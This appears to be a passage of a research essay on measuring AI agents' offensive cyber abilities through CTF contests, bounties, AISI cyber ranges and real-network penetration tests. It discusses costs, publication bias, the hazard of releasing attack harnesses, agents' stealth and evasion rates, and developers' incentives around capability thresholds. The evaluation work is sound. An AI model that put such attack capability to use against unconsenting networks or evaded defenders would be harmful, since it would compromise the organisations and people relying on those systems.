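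| Computing and model usage in the final, $359,000 | Distinct flaw found | 79 | About $4,500 |
| DARPA's planned prizes, $29.5 million | Distinct flaw found in either round | 102 | About $290,000 |

The $290,000 figure overstates the cost of finding a flaw, because the prizes also paid for two years of development. So that others could use the results, DARPA required teams to agree to release their systems under an approved open-source licence as a condition of accepting prize money and competing in the final. Anyone who reuses one of these systems avoids most, but not all, of the original cost. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many software maintainers need something that runs cheaply on one machine.

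Larger computing budgets would probably not have improved the results much. Each finalist had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models, but together the teams used well under half of the $945,000 available. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Three systems struggled badly to keep running, and a system that applied standard methods reliably could have finished in the top three. One of the smallest teams, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, used AI to write over 90% of its code and came fourth.

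### The comparison with bug bounties

Companies have long paid bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws in their products. As in a contest, the outsiders are not paid for unsuccessful work. DARPA compares its $152 per task with bounties that range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty has to pay for a researcher's time, while the $152 appears to cover only computing and model usage. In a discussion published by DARPA, Kathleen Fisher called it "super, super cheap" compared with the time a person would need. That comparison, too, leaves out the time people spent building the systems.

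Besides paying rewards, companies have to get reports assessed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research that found a median delay of 9.7 days before a company or platform had assessed a report. They also say that most successful programmes belong to large, well-funded organisations, and that the best researchers prefer programmes that pay well. Alias Robotics promotes CAI as an alternative to reward programmes, so it has an interest in drawing attention to their faults.

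Contest organisers avoid most of this assessment work by using flags, but testers probably prefer well-paid work when choosing elicitation bounties too. A skilled tester who can earn thousands of dollars for a software flaw has little financial reason to enter a contest with a top AI prize of $750.

The analogy is weaker for the value of what the sponsor buys. A company can fix any serious flaw that somebody reports, but a captured flag helps a developer only if it changes the developer's estimate of what the model can do. Safety decisions also require evidence from failed attempts. When salaried testers spend a month on a task and fail, they can record what they tried and how much computing power they used. If nobody claims a bounty, the model may be incapable of the task, or perhaps no skilled team thought the prize was worth pursuing.

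### What in-house work might cost

Petrov and Volkov claim that contests are cheap but don't give the cost of an in-house evaluation for comparison. Developers' reports may not give it either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves out the harness, token use and cost behind its CTF scores, even though some challenges took up to 30 attempts.

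Palisade's earlier work on InterCode-CTF cost roughly $20,000, assuming the researcher who ran the experiments worked on them full-time for the five weeks (about 200 hours) at $100 an hour. This is more than twice the prize pool for AI vs. Humans, but less than half of the $51,700 in labour that two of the entrants alone put in. The contest therefore looks cheaper than the single researcher if only the sponsor's costs are counted, but more expensive once the entrants' labour is included.

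Zhang and colleagues provide another example of what a small team spends when the harness already exists. They gave two AI agents the inputs that triggered the 63 planted flaws and asked them to write patches. Claude Code correctly patched 33 flaws for $119.53 in model usage, and MultiRetrieval patched 31 for $221.69. Checking each agent's patches by hand took a person-week, which would cost $4,000 at the same hourly rate. Including labour, each correct patch cost about $125 with Claude Code and $136 with MultiRetrieval.

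Hand-checking was necessary because many patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong (20 of 53 for Claude Code and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval). A CTF avoids most of this labour, but only by limiting the tasks to those where finding a flag shows that the task was solved.

A developer needs its in-house team for unreleased models anyway, so the choice is between a contest and extra staff time. At $100 an hour, $7,500 pays for 75 hours, or nearly two weeks of one person's work. A colleague might have noticed the missing network connection in Palisade's harness much sooner. But two weeks would not be enough to build another CAI, and a contest can let a sponsor benefit from such a tool without paying to develop it.

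### Can small prizes last?

Petrov and Volkov hope that AI tracks may need "little or no ongoing funding" once they become popular. Hundreds of CTFs take place each year, and their organisers already pay the other running costs. Entering is also getting easier, since a hobbyist with an off-the-shelf tool such as Claude Code may need only an evening to prepare a strong entry.

The prizes in 2025 did not cover the cost of professional labour. CAI's $750 would pay for seven and a half hours at $100 an hour, less than half the time Imperturbable's builder spent. Entrants must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or publicity, and these may weaken as good AI results become ordinary. None of the nine security start-ups that Palisade invited to AI vs. Humans accepted, though Palisade had expected the publicity to attract them.

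Alias Robotics has entered many contests but may lose interest in the usual Jeopardy-style format. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that this format is obsolete as a test of security skill and that organisers should switch to attack-and-defence events. Organisers could make the puzzles harder so that a win would again attract attention, but harder puzzles take more labour and tokens.

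If enthusiasm fades, sponsors will have to pay more of the real cost. Paying six teams for 17 hours each would cost $10,200, and paying one team for 500 hours would cost $50,000. Model usage could add between about $600 and more than $30,000. The lower figure assumes that each of six teams spends as much as the best run in the university contest cost. The higher figure assumes that each team runs 20 challenges once, using 50 million tokens per challenge, at the lower of the two token prices.

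A sponsor could reduce the risk to entrants by paying their computing costs in advance, as AISI did when it gave selected applicants £2,000. This would help people with good ideas and little money, but the sponsor would also pay for failures. Alternatively, it could pay only for solutions to challenges that no earlier agent had solved. That would keep its bill low whenever the contest found nothing new, but professional teams would probably want a much larger prize to take the risk.

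## Who takes part and what gets published

A larger prize might not attract professional teams, because some of the firms Palisade most wanted in AI vs. Humans had little to gain from a public score. Palisade invited start-ups that build offensive AI, researchers who had published on hacking agents, and frontier AI developers. The table gives the responses that Petrov and Volkov recorded.

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came without an invitation |
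|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-AI start-ups | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Research groups | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI developers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only 2 of the 14 invitations succeeded, and most of the start-ups never replied. Alias Robotics, the one start-up that competed, had approached Palisade on its own initiative. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the firms they contacted had little use for publicity, either because these firms serve specific customers and don't need public proof, or because they already have other credentials, such as a high rank in a bug bounty programme.

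Entering could also hurt an established security company's reputation. Imperturbable's builder, an individual, matched Alias Robotics' score with a small fraction of the work, and a company would not want to explain a result like that to its customers.

Petrov and Volkov write that the near-perfect scores highlight "the power of crowdsourcing", but they count only five outside teams. The best score shows only what those teams managed in the time they chose to spend. If the nine start-ups had been as good, on average, as the teams that took part, adding them would have raised the expected best score by almost 4 points, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between entrants' scores. As specialist firms, the start-ups might well have been better than average, which would make the increase larger. AI vs. Humans was too easy to show such a difference, and of the outside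 teams that Palisade invited back for the harder Cyber Apocalypse, only Alias Robotics took part.

The published list of entrants may be incomplete. Hack The Box counted eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges, but Petrov and Volkov's paper lists only seven agents, four of which solved 19. Three people approached Palisade, and the paper names only two of their teams. The third may have run the missing agent, in which case the main published account omits one of the top scores.

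Recruitment soon became easier. Eight months later, 156 AI teams registered for Neurogrid, a Hack The Box contest with $50,000 in AI credits, and 120 attempted at least one challenge, according to OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The low turnout in March 2025 may therefore have reflected a new format and a small prize more than a lasting shortage of teams.

### Reasons to show ability or to hide it

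A developer has reasons to want both a low score and a high one. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may have to pay for stronger safeguards and delay the release. But strong models attract customers, especially security firms, which want a model that understands attacks. The most commercially convenient score would impress buyers and stay just below the threshold. OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical shows that a developer can accept a less convenient result.

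A developer that enters contests privately can also choose when to tell the public. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), which did not appear until August, reports that the company had been "quietly entering" Claude throughout the year. If FCT was Anthropic's team, as seems likely, readers of Palisade's paper had seen the score in May without learning whose it was. Anthropic reported Claude's failures as well as its successes, but few people outside the company would have noticed if it had left the failures out.

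Start-ups gain customers by publishing their wins, but they may lose their advantage if they publish their methods. Alias Robotics publishes the code of the CAI harness but sells access to alias1, the model it credits for much of its later success. XBOW also had a commercial interest in crediting its own platform for GPT-5's results.

Independent entrants usually have no product to protect. An unknown person with a good score needs to convince others that the agent earned it, and the easiest way is to show how the agent did it. The individual behind 0ca's Neurogrid entry therefore had good reason to publish the agent's attempts in detail, and the write-up also advertises the author's skill.

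Organisers also have products to sell. Hack The Box's account of AI vs. Humans ends by promoting its platform as a testbench for AI agents, along with its training courses and product demonstrations. The same article says web exploitation and binary puzzles were "all fair game" for the agents, although the contest had only cryptography and reverse engineering. For a 2026 contest that allows AI as a co-pilot, Hack The Box advertised prizes worth up to $38,000, mostly access to its own courses and practice labs. Such prizes cost the organiser less than cash and may turn winners into regular customers.

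Palisade wants to draw attention to the risks of AI. It later ran a contest for examples of AI agents misbehaving, with "viral potential" as one of the judging criteria (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). Captured flags determined the scores at AI vs. Humans, so Palisade's aim is no reason to doubt them. But it may help explain why the abstract of the paper on that competition gives CAI's rank among all registered teams, while the less striking rank among active teams appears only later.

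### What each party released

Palisade released the performance data from AI vs. Humans, so anyone can recalculate the ranks. But its paper describes the designs of only four of the seven agents. The other three were Cyagent, which solved 18 challenges; Project S1ngularity, which solved 14; and FCT, which did well, though readers can't find out how.

0ca released much more about a single entry. The write-up lists 30 solved challenges, links most of them to a full record of the model's reasoning and commands, and states that two of these records are missing. It also lists the challenges that the agent failed and names three challenges that the top human team solved but no AI team did. Developers can use these three to see where the agents' limits may lie.

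This openness also lets readers question 0ca's summary, which they could not do with a scoreboard that showed only the 38 captured flags. 0ca writes that the agent worked "without any manual intervention", but also describes five solves as "human-in-the-loop" and reports encouraging agents to try new approaches when they gave up.

Alias Robotics published a paper about its own victories. In it, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give both CAI's highest rank during each contest and its final rank.

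| Contest in 2025 | Highest rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 6 | 21 (20 by Palisade's count) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT CTF | 1 | 6 |
| Pointer Overflow | 14 | 21 |
| Neurogrid | 1 | 1 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues treat CAI's highest rank during a contest as though it were the result. In their conclusion, they claim first place at the Dragos contest, which tested attacks on industrial systems, although CAI held first place only around the seventh and eighth hours. They also average the five highest ranks to place CAI ahead of 99% of teams. The highest rank is a fair measure of speed, especially when the operators stopped CAI early, but almost any team looks better if it can pick its best moment in each contest.

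Their comparison of speeds at Neurogrid contains a clear error. The results section reports that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes and that 0ca's agent took more than 24 hours to do the same. The discussion then gives the 24 hours as the time "human teams" needed, and the conclusion claims a twentyfold speed advantage over humans. 0ca's agent had started on a free model to save money, so even the comparison between the two agents partly reflects their teams' budgets.

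Developers' system cards usually cover more tests and more failures than a start-up's account of its wins, but they can omit details needed to interpret a score. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives no time limits or cost per solved challenge, and that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 only on internal benchmarks. These criticisms are fair, though their paper's own cost figures are projections for round numbers of tokens, not totals for the five contests.

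Some organisers publish little beyond the winners. The high-school division of the 2026 iCTF, a student contest, had 39 challenges, 16 of them "agentic". Anthropic paid for that division's prizes. UCSB (2026), which runs the contest, announced that the division's teams had submitted 310 flags but did not say how many came from the agentic challenges.

### Missing losses and missing teams

Teams seldom write about contests in which they did badly. Of the 120 AI teams that attempted a challenge at Neurogrid, roughly a quarter completed none. A detailed account of one of those entries could be as informative as the winner's. Palisade, however, reported and explained its own agents' poor results at Cyber Apocalypse.

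When only winners publish, AI agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose 120 teams each have an independent 1% chance of solving a challenge. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 70%. If one team succeeds and publishes its solution while the others publish nothing, readers will see one success and no failures. They can correctly conclude that the model can solve the challenge, but they may badly overestimate how often an attacker could repeat that success.

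The record can also make AI look weaker than it is. The nine start-ups that stayed away from AI vs. Humans may have had better agents than the teams that competed. Developers may hold unpublished results, and criminals and intelligence agencies have reason to keep their tools out of public contests. These omissions lower estimates of the best performance anyone can get, whereas failures missing from the record mostly inflate estimates of how dependable agents are, so nobody can say whether one effect outweighs the other.

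Some AI results also appear under human names. An organiser of the 2026 RITSEC contest, sylvie, describes trying to enforce a ban on autonomous AI solving. The organisers included puzzles that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time, so that very fast solutions would stand out. They also required teams to submit each flag immediately, so teams could not claim to have been saving flags up. Players who break such a ban will naturally hide what their agents did.

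In contests that allow AI, players have little reason to limit their use of it. The security firm OtterSec argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI has made scores depend less on a player's skill, leaving only very hard challenges to separate the best players. That could discourage beginners, who no longer see their progress on the scoreboard, and the people who write the challenges. Elicitation contests depend on both groups for new tasks and human comparison data.

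### The hazard of publishing a better harness

Successful elicitation can produce a working attack tool. If a team publishes a much better harness, an attacker can download it and get much of the same improvement. Nobody can patch a published harness the way a software company can patch a reported flaw. The model's developer can block the harness's use only if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

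Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that tools like CAI lower the barriers for attackers, and say they report the vulnerabilities they find to vendors before publication. They argue that wider access mostly helps defenders, because states and organised criminals already have advanced capabilities while the defenders of industrial systems lack resources. This argument is reasonable for well-funded attackers but much weaker for people with little expertise, who gain the most from a ready-made tool and are a main concern behind developers' capability thresholds.

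A team could instead disclose its work in stages. It could publish its score and a list of failures straight away, since these give an attacker little help. It could hand the harness privately to the model's developer or a body such as AISI, and after a fixed period the team and the recipient could decide whether to release the harness publicly. This would give the developer time to respond without letting it suppress the result.

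Gray Swan kept much more private in its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a six-week contest at the end of 2025. People competed for $100,000 in cash and prizes by breaking into test systems, with or without the help of AI agents. Contestants had to keep their exploits secret until 30 days after the contest ended and were not allowed to try to identify the models under test. Gray Swan promised to publish only aggregated findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and AISI sponsor the company's contests in general.

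These rules reduce the risk of misuse, but they keep outsiders from learning which developer's model did best. Gray Swan offered to consider the top performers for confidential work with AI companies. Such contracts give people a strong incentive to enter, and they may make the best methods confidential as soon as a contest finds them.

An organiser can check an agent with hidden tasks and replayed runs while keeping its code private. In *AgentCTF x AgentXploit*, a contest run by Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, teams submitted agents that attacked known flaws in AI and web software. The organisers scored them on 10 public tasks and 10 hidden ones, and replayed full runs to verify the results. DeoGaze had the highest public score among the top four teams, 4.9, but finished third with an overall average of 4.0, which implies a score of 3.1 on the hidden tasks.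 Hidden tasks give teams a reason to build agents that work on unfamiliar tasks too.

### Rules that reward evidence

Contest rules can also make teams publish more, or at least disclose more to the organiser. DARPA made open-source release a condition of its prize money. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the language-model contest at CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, each flag earned points only if the team supplied its full conversation logs or the untampered record of its agent's actions. The organisers read these records and gave no points for a correct flag that appeared suddenly, without supporting steps.

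In 2025, the contest also offered up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised agents with detailed records, even if they had solved nothing. This gave teams a reason to hand in their logs even when an unusual idea failed. It partly corrects the bias towards publishing successes, though the public benefits only if the organisers release or analyse the records.

Other parts of the scoring suit education better than elicitation. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of basic points given for solved challenges fell from 50% to 30%, and the share for creativity rose from 30% to 50%. Judges had to assess creativity, which brought back the subjectivity that flags avoid. The rules also banned public solutions and outside code, but an attacker would use both. A contest meant to find the most a model can do should probably allow outside code and require teams to declare it.

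Records of failed attempts can show why agents failed, as in Tang and colleagues' university contest. The autonomous agents correctly identified the main features of one hard challenge but often failed to act on them. Some also couldn't run certain tools because the set-up withheld administrator privileges for security reasons. A human team working with an AI assistant solved the first part of the challenge. Judging from the logs, better access and some human guidance might have helped the agents, although their scores alone would have made the challenge seem simply beyond the models.

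If organisers pay for failures, teams could submit long records of half-hearted attempts. An organiser could limit payment to a few important challenges and require a minimum token budget for each, but someone would still have to read the entries. Palisade's later contest for misbehaving agents received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, worth $3,750 in total. To handle the volume, Palisade asked for each entry in a standard software container, ran an agent in it and had a language model screen the logs before people studied the examples. It published the dataset of submissions as well as the winners, so other researchers can examine the failed entries.

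An organiser could also reserve part of the prize money for the largest gain over a reference agent whose score is measured before the contest. If Palisade had used its own Claude Code agent as the reference, it would have paid out none of this money in AI vs. Humans, where no outsider solved more challenges than that agent. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI would have earned a reward for solving 15 more challenges than Palisade's agent. Prizes would then depend on new information about hidden ability rather than finishing order. But the organiser has to choose a strong reference agent and announce it in advance, because a weak one would make the crowd's contribution look larger than it was.

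### Earlier bounties and what came of them

The idea of paying outsiders to examine AI systems is older than elicitation bounties. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that developers try "bias and safety bounties", modelled on bug bounties. They argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them.

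Their proposal anticipated several difficulties that elicitation bounties now face. They warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance, which fits Palisade's experience with recruitment. They also warned that badly specified bounties could create perverse incentives, and that a programme that accepts private submissions needs explicit rules for handling them promptly. They argued that a sponsor might reasonably pay for information about a problem that has no ready fix, because accurate documentation is valuable in itself. This argument directly supports elicitation bounties, because better evidence of what a model can do is information of this kind.

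Later programmes mostly paid for tests. In *Bounty*, which predates March 2024, METR asked for ideas, specifications and finished tasks for measuring AI agents. Each task had to take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some would take more than 20. METR also wanted to be confident that a success or failure reflected ability and not a bug in the task. Outsiders supplied the tasks, and METR could do the elicitation itself.

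The AI Security Institute (AISI) also asked for harnesses in its late 2024 programme. It offered £100 to £200 per hour of development, or about £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful evaluation task, and extended its deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected. A few months later, Palisade offered publicity and a chance at a prize, and had much less success with professionals. The comparison is loose, because AISI was buying different work from a wider group, but it suggests that some skilled outsiders will take part if the sponsor pays for their time. AISI does not appear to have published how many proposals it accepted, or whether models performed better with any harness it bought than with its own.

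Large developers have adopted a narrower version of the 2020 idea. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre welcomed new programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic that reward people for finding ways around a model's safeguards. These bounties pay for faults that the developer can and wants to fix, whereas an elicitation bounty may pay for evidence that obliges the developer to delay a product. A government institute or independent funder has no product to delay, so it is better placed to sponsor an elicitation bounty and to insist that the scores be published whatever they are.

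## Which offensive abilities each route covers

A sponsor also has to decide what kind of hacking to fund, because a contest can only reveal the abilities that its tasks require. Real attackers have to find a way in, link many steps together, avoid notice and keep their access after the break-in, which is called persistence. They may also face defenders trying to throw them out. The common test formats differ widely in how many of these abilities they require and to what degree.

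| Format | Target | Linked steps | Stealth | Persistence | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy-style puzzle | Given, with a planted flaw | Few | None | None | None |
| Attack-and-defence contest | Given services, the same for all teams | Few per attack, repeated for hours or days | Some, since rivals can patch what they notice | Rewarded, as fresh flags keep appearing | The other teams |
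| Cyber range | Given goal on a simulated network | Dozens | Little, unless alerts carry a penalty | Needed to move between machines | Usually none |
| Live bug-hunting | A real organisation or product with unknown flaws | One or more | Little, since the owner has agreed | Seldom rewarded | Real staff, who may hold back |

Contests for AI agents have mostly used puzzles, while in-house teams and commissioned evaluators have moved towards cyber ranges and real software. UK AISI made this move because the public CTF challenges it had been adapting were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models, and poor at representing the monitoring that an intruder has to avoid (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

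### Claude's seven competitions in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Five were puzzle contests, and the other two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams keep a network running while human attackers supplied by the organisers try to break in.

| Competition | Task | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
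| CCDC qualifier, February | Defend a network for 8 hours | – | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | Puzzles, from beginner to expert | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Puzzles | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| CCDC regional, March | Defend a network for 16 hours | – | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Very hard puzzles | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Very hard puzzles | 0 | – |
| Airbnb, June | Puzzles, for invited technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

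These scores come from models that are long out of date, but they show how much an assessment of a model's ability depends on which contest is used. AI vs. Humans and PlaidCTF were less than three weeks apart, and Claude had probably changed little in between.

The theory of exam design, which Peters used for his time horizons, explains why we learn so little from the near-perfect score in the first and the zero in the second. In that theory, the information a challenge provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model solves it. A challenge provides the most information when p is 50%, about a fifth as much when p is 95% or 5%, and about a twenty-fifth as much when p is 99% or 1%. PicoCTF and the Airbnb contest, where Claude solved 78% and 50% of the challenges, therefore measured its ability much better than the other three puzzle contests.

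The defensive contests exposed failures that would not have appeared in a short puzzle. One server in the CCDC regional showed anyone who logged in an animated aquarium drawn in text characters, which filled Claude's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost. In the qualifier, Claude eventually stopped working and began what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination". The company does not fully understand why. An attacker's agent that ran for many hours could fail in similar ways.

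Claude's ranks in the two defensive contests are hard to interpret. The attackers went easier on it than on the human teams in the qualifier, and in the regional it didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. Anthropic's staff also mistakenly gave it an outdated version of a command-line tool for the qualifier. With a better tool in the regional, it managed a network of several machines much more coherently.

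### GPT-5 later that year

By November 2025, AI's record in hard puzzle contests looked very different. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, which the paper counts among the year's top eight Jeopardy-style contests. GPT-5 also finished 49th of 474 teams in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the easier snakeCTF.

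Palisade's researchers put very little work into elicitation. They either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT, with a short prompt telling the model it was a professional CTF player, or ran it in Codex. If ChatGPT's solution was wrong, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake.

One challenge GPT-5 solved, called Empties, gave players 19 signed messages and the source code of the system that signed them. The system hid its secret key by combining each bit with random noise, but the noise contained 58% zeros and only 42% ones. The messages provided 760 noisy observations of each bit in the key. About 441 of these should be ones if the bit is 1, and only about 319 if it is 0. This gap is much larger than ordinary chance variation, so GPT-5 could recover the key by counting.

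GPT-5 solved the Empties challenge in 35 minutes. Of the 368 active teams, 32 solved it. Their median time was nearly six hours, though the fastest took 25 minutes. The teams' times are counted from when the organisers published the challenge, so they include sleep and work on other puzzles.

Reworr and colleagues conclude that public AI outperforms 93% of human experts in elite competitions, which is too strong because their comparison includes every active team, whatever its experience. GPT-5 solved only 10 challenges across all three contests, but in a very hard contest solving a few is enough to place high. Even so, results within seven months showed that Claude's two scores of zero in April were not a limit on AI.

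GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS contest before more human teams overtook it. Claude had also lost ground at Airbnb, where it was 4th after solving 13 challenges in the first hour but solved only two more over the next two days. Agents solve the easier challenges very quickly, and the best human teams catch up by solving the harder ones.

An AI entrant competed in the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul, in July 2026. The organisers had developed it with the university KAIST for the 24-hour final, according to 정 in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*, a Korean news report. The entrant was 7th at one point, according to 김 (2026), who reported from the event in *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*. It finished 18th, according to 유 (2026) in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*.

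That rank is better than it sounds, because the AI was competing against a small group of very strong teams. 박 (2026) explains in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* that the 3,333 entrants took part in the online qualifier and only 20 teams advanced to the general final. 유 also reports that combining several AI models was decisive for winning, so the result doesn't show that people working without AI would have beaten it.

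### The 32-step range

Even a hard puzzle usually tests one skill at a time, but AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, from the first look around a company's network to taking it over completely. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

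The increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Together, the two checkpoints finished nine of their 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of those nine by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed the Cooling Tower range, which the earlier one could not, so a real improvement is likely.

A long attack is much harder than its individual steps. If one failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 steps in only about 3% of attempts. It would need to succeed at about 96% of the steps to finish 30% of attempts, and at more than 98% to finish 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. But they show how a small improvement in reliability can turn a model that rarely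 completes an attack into one that often does, while hardly changing its score on puzzles.

A puzzle contest would not have revealed that Mythos Preview could complete such an attack. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, but that score did not show whether it could sustain an operation across a whole network. Most outside teams couldn't have entered the model in a contest anyway, because Anthropic restricted access to it.

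AISI's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, show more directly that puzzles and ranges can produce different results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. A puzzle contest might have ranked GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as equals. AISI can't say whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also treats results from its few ranges as weaker evidence than results from its many short tasks.

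Token costs need not keep contest teams from using ranges. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the rates Alias Robotics gave for Opus 4.5, a run of the same length would cost more than $500. The difference may come from discounts on text the model has already processed, but it shows that cost estimates for this kind of testing can be wrong by a large factor.

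### A harder range falls

The Last Ones contained planted flaws and weak defences. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every run. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved it.

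The range simulates a company with separate corporate, management and research sections. The agent starts with no passwords and must recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research section. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range.

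Some features of the set-up made the attack easier. A router mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. According to Help Net Security, the range had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to alerts, and one set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

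Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run when AISI first used Zero Energy, so the test distinguishes them only by time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, and cost $429 compared with $168.

### Agents and professionals on a real network

A simulated network is still much tidier than a real one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers scored every valid flaw by its severity and how technically demanding it was to find and exploit.

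The top professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built for the study, came second with 95.2. Its supervising agent creates as many helper agents as it needs and writes instructions for each, and a separate component checks findings before submitting them. The version that came second used a mixture of models and submitted 11 findings, nine of which were valid.

Another version of ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5 alone. On the Cybench collection of puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, the harness that came with the collection. Lin and colleagues attribute that difference to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS could save its progress, clear its context and continue for the full ten hours. A puzzle contest between the two harnesses would probably have ended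 in a near tie, and the organiser would not have learned that one was much more dangerous on a real network.

The study also produced some evidence of latent capability. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the agent hints of varying strength. It found each flaw with at least one type of hint. They conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one.

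People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but the ARTEMIS agent struggled with the graphical interface, reported some lesser faults and moved on. On an older server, the professionals gave up because modern browsers would not load the control page, while ARTEMIS broke in using a command-line tool that bypassed the browsers' restriction. A contest or in-house test with only text-based tasks would hide the agent's weakness with graphical interfaces.

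The ten professionals, who tested a large real network, found 49 different flaws between them. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people each, so an eleventh tester might well have found something new. This is good evidence for using many independent testers. Seven agents in AI vs. Humans, by contrast, solved largely the same puzzles.

### Getting past defenders

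Testing on a real network doesn't necessarily measure stealth. The university's IT staff knew about the study and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. AISI's range The Last Ones has no penalty for triggering alerts. An agent could do well in both tests even if the same behavior would get it detected and removed from a well-guarded company's network within minutes.

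Irregular tests evasion separately. On its short challenges, Astra succeeded 100% of the time in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% of the time in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In evasion, which puzzles leave out, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so Irregular found no meaningful progress. Someone who looked only at puzzles could easily overestimate how ready Astra was to attack a defended target.

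Attack-and-defence contests provide human opponents, which most in-house tests and ranges lack. The 2026 DEF CON final used this format and allowed unlimited use of AI (이, *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*). A team's rank there reflects its human players as well as its agents. CCDC could better isolate the AI's ability if its organisers let an AI agent join the attackers for part of the event. The students would then try to detect and remove the agent on a closed network, and the organisers could record how long it kept its access.

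### Have puzzle contests run their course?

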